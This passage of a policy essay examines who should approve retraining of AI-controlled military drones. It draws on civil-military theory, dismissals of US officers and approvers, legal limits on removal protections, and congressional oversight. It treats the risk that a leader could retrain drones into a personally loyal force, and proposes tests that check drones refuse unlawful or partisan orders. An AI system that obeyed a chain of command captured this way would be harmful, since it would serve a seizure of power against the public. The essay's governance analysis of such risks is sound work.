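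Huntington's theory gives officers a strong claim to decide how drones recognise tanks, but a weak one to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Retraining makes that boundary hard to maintain, because one set of training examples can change both a drone's accuracy and its caution. Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) criticised the whole idea of a separate military sphere, arguing that successful wartime leaders such as Lincoln and Churchill questioned their generals closely about military details. That argument would give a minister a reason to read the approval file.

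Peter Feaver, who also wrote the study of nuclear custody *Guarding the guardians*, treats civilians as principals and the military as their agent in *Armed Servants* (2003). The agent can "work", by doing what civilians want in the way they want it, or "shirk", by following its own preferences. In simplified form, officers shirk when

gain from doing it their way > chance of punishment × cost of punishment

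Feaver holds that civilians have a right to be wrong. An officer may know better than the minister how many enemy trucks will escape if the drones become more cautious. But that knowledge does not determine how many escaped trucks the public should accept to save one farm worker, and voters can remove a minister who chooses badly.

The threat of punishment cannot keep a drone run by a trained model obedient, though it might work on an officer who fears losing a career. Civilians would have to check how the model is disposed to behave before deployment, and apply the incentives Feaver describes to the officers, engineers and suppliers who shape it.

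### The case against an officer's veto

Suppose a new government has promised voters fewer civilian deaths, and its defence minister lawfully orders engineers to make the drones hold fire in 30% of ambiguous scenes instead of 10%. A joint approval rule that gives commanders a veto would let a commander block the change without disobeying anyone.

With human pilots, the minister could have changed the orders on the first day. With drones, the veto would preserve the previous government's policy in their weights after voters had rejected it. A commander could get much the same result without using the veto, by letting the minister know that only figures below 15% would be acceptable. The public might never learn of this bargaining.

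The commander would also influence the evidence. If the commander says that caution will get soldiers killed, a minister can't easily check the claim, because it rests on local intelligence and the commander's own experience. In Feaver's terms, a veto turns the commander from an agent into a second, unelected principal.

Over time the veto could politicise the officers. If one general can block a government's policy on the use of force, every party has reason to care about that general's opinions and to promote sympathetic officers. Civilian leaders would drift towards the subjective control that Huntington warned against.

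These objections apply more to some approvers than to others. Civilians can reasonably let one agent block another, such as a lawyer stopping a commander's unlawful plan. The problem arises when an agent can block a lawful decision by the elected government.

### Limiting the officer's refusal

Britain already has a procedure that lets an official object to a minister's plan but not block it. The senior civil servant in each ministry answers to Parliament for its spending. If a minister's plan fails one of four tests (regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility), the civil servant can ask for a written direction. The minister may then order the spending and takes responsibility for it. The objection goes to Parliament's auditor, and the government normally publishes the direction. In 2022 the Home Office's senior civil servant asked for a direction because there was too little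 evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would be value for money. The home secretary gave the direction, and the plan went ahead.

Spending is an imperfect comparison, because the government cannot always publish military decisions and can't undo a strike. But a similar procedure would answer most of the case against the veto. A commander could refuse to approve retraining only on stated grounds, such as:

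- the engineers have not finished the agreed tests, or have delivered a different version from the one they tested;
- the troops who rely on the drones have not had time to prepare;
- the change would make the drones obey someone outside the lawful chain of command, or stop them refusing manifestly unlawful orders.

Disagreement with the policy would not be on the list. The commander could still argue against the policy, and the minister should listen, but the objection would not stop the change.

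The President could overrule the first two objections in a signed order that identified the exact model version, gave reasons and attached the commander's objection. Congress would receive the whole document within a few days. The elected leader would keep the final say but could not later claim to have had no warning.

A presidential override makes no sense for the third objection, because the President may be the person trying to build a loyal force. The law could instead keep any version that draws this objection out of service until a court or Congress settles the dispute. An elected government would lose very little, since no legitimate policy requires drones that obey a party.

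An officer might disguise a policy disagreement as a concern about loyalty. To prevent this, any objection based on loyalty would need evidence, such as results from tests that change only the sender of an order. The objection would lapse after 30 days unless an independent reviewer found it plausible.

### When one leader can dismiss every approver

Requiring three signatures provides little protection if the same person can remove all three signatories. By law, the Joint Chiefs serve "at the pleasure of the President" (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The senior civilian officials at the Pentagon are political appointees, and the Defense Secretary dismissed top military lawyers in 2025, which showed that legal advisers can be removed too.

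Suppose each of three independent approvers has a 60% chance of blocking a harmful change, so that 6.4% of such changes get all three signatures. If a leader who wants the change can replace anyone who refuses, up to twice for each post, the chance that three people in a row refuse is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The leader therefore has a 78.4% chance of getting a signature from any given post, and a 0.784³, or about 48%, chance of getting all three. With up to four replacements for each post, the chance of getting all three is about 78%. The true figures would probably be higher, because the leader would choose replacements for their willingness to sign, and the remaining approvers would notice what had happened to their colleagues.

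Removals on this scale have recently happened in the United States, although none is known to have concerned the training of AI. The New York Times' *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation* (2025) counted at least two dozen generals and admirals whom Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had fired or sidelined in nine months, and called this without precedent in recent decades. Axios' *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (2026) records how early several of them left:

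| Officer | Post | Usual term | Time served | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General CQ Brown | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 years | About 16 months | President Trump fired him |
| General David Allvin | Air Force chief of staff | 4 years | About half the term | Announced his retirement; the Pentagon had reportedly planned to ask for it |
| General James Mingus | Army vice chief of staff | 3 years | Less than 2 years | Reportedly forced into early retirement |
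| Admiral Alvin Holsey | Head of US Southern Command | 3 years | About 1 year | Announced his retirement |

Holsey's post matters most for retraining, because a regional commander would be the natural person to approve a change in how readily the drones fire. Civilian officials also left. Hegseth fired Navy Secretary John Phelan in April 2026, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigned at the end of August. So people from all three groups that would jointly approve changes have lost or left their posts under the same leadership.

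Elected leaders are entitled to choose their generals. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly opposing the government's policy in Korea, and scholars often cite the dismissal as an example of civilian control working. Hegseth takes a similar view of the recent changes, including his removal of the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, in April 2026. Agence France-Presse's *Hegseth fires top US army general in new shake-up* (2026) reported his position that the President was simply choosing the leaders he wanted.

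The public knew why MacArthur was dismissed, but it is often much harder to tell why officers have lost their posts since 2025. In October 2026 Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's top planner, about a year after pushing out the previous one. *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) cites an anonymous source who gave a lack of confidence as the reason, while CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner* reports that an official blamed leaks to the media.

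The removal most relevant to approvers is that of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Axios, Hegseth fired Kruse in August 2025 after the agency reportedly produced an assessment of US strikes on Iran that angered Trump. The Pentagon never officially gave a reason, so the connection is unproven, but the firing could still discourage approvers from reporting unwelcome findings.

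Planned cuts could make the reasons for removing an officer still harder to identify. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the active-duty military to cut 20% of its four-star officers, which the administration justified as efficiency. Critics worried that this could politicise the force, according to Fortune (2025). Cook reports that Hegseth has since promised to cut the total number of generals and admirals by a fifth. During a reduction that large, a leader could remove an officer who withholds approval and present the removal as an ordinary saving.

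### Would fixed terms help?

Brown, Allvin and Mingus all held posts with set terms but left early. A term stops a leader from dismissing someone only if the law also limits the reasons for removal, for example to misconduct or neglect of duty.

Giving that protection to a commander with a veto would weaken civilian control further, because the government could neither overrule nor replace the officer. The protection better suits people who report findings but do not direct forces, such as the head of an independent test office or the lawyer who examines a new firing rule. The government could still remove the commander, who would have only the limited power of refusal described above.

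Staggered terms could also prevent a president from choosing all the protected officials in a single four-year term. If three officials each served six years and one post fell vacant every two years, the president would normally fill two posts in that time. An earlier president would have appointed the third official, and one honest report can be enough to expose a dangerous change. A president who served eight years would fill all three posts.

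The US Constitution may limit Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single director of a powerful consumer agency from dismissal by the president. A president would have an even stronger argument for the power to dismiss an official who approves weapons, because the president is commander in chief.

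The head of the Government Accountability Office has firmer protection, since the term is 15 years and only Congress can remove them. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Someone in a similar position could therefore inspect a retrained model and report any problems to Congress, but probably could not be one of the officials who must sign off on the change.

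Control over promotions is another way to pressure an approver. Existing law forbids officials to coerce or reprimand the boards that recommend officers for promotion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for 2026 also requires notice to Congress if the President or the Defense Secretary removes an officer's name from a board's report for any reason other than misconduct. Congress could extend both rules to the officers who report on retrained models.

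### What a legislature could do

A legislature can approve military decisions directly. The German parliament must consent before the government sends forces on an armed mission abroad. It can accept or reject the government's proposal but not rewrite it, and in an emergency the government may act first and seek consent afterwards. This works because Germany starts few such missions and legislators can understand each one. Parliament could not give similar attention to an AI model that is updated every week.

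The US Constitution rules out some arrangements that look like joint approval. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress could not overturn an executive decision alone, because both houses must pass a bill and present it to the President. The Coons–Reed bill, which would let a single committee block certain exemptions for autonomous weapons, could face a challenge on the same grounds.

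Congress can require the President to report a decision and wait before carrying it out. It already does this for large arms sales, but it can stop a sale only by passing a resolution that the President may veto. In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both chambers voted to block the sales, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. A similar rule for retraining military AI would give Congress time to object but little power to prevent the change.

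The funding condition that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose is stronger than the arms sales rule because, if Congress does nothing, an arms sale goes ahead, but money under the funding condition stays unavailable until the government proves that the AI follows the law. A president who wanted to remove the condition would need Congress to pass a new law.

Any such condition works only if the executive respects it. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (Cassidy and Swick, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has denied that Congress can limit its power in some respects and has refused outright to follow some of Congress's directions. Cassidy and Swick argue that Congress would have to respond through funding, investigations and even impeachment. The White House (2026) has thanked the House Armed Services Committee for limiting "problematic provisions" in the new defence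 bill that would restrict the administration's ability to operate.

Cassidy and Swick attribute much of Congress's reluctance to party politics, since members of the President's party fear that he will back a rival against them. A committee led by that party may ignore a warning about a force loyal to its own leader. Reports of objections and overrulings should therefore go to senior members of both parties at the same time, as reports on covert operations do. The minority could then demand a hearing, though it could not block a change alone, and the majority could not claim that it had not been told.

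Congress is also moving towards more disclosure about removals. The House and Senate committees' defence bills for 2027 would both require notice within five days when generals or admirals lose certain senior posts early, and the Senate version would add a detailed report within 30 days. Neither bill's removal provision would restrict the grounds for dismissal. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The House narrowly passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill that month in protest at the war with Iran, and it had not advanced by late October.

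Congress could write a short list of permanent requirements into law, rather than approve each update, and leave testers to check every version against it. Congress would need to vote again only to change the list. The drones would have to refuse orders to attack legislators, judges or peaceful crowds, and accept orders only through the lawful chain of command. Testers could also simulate a transfer of power, to confirm that at noon on 20 January the fleet stops accepting the outgoing president's orders and starts accepting the new president's.
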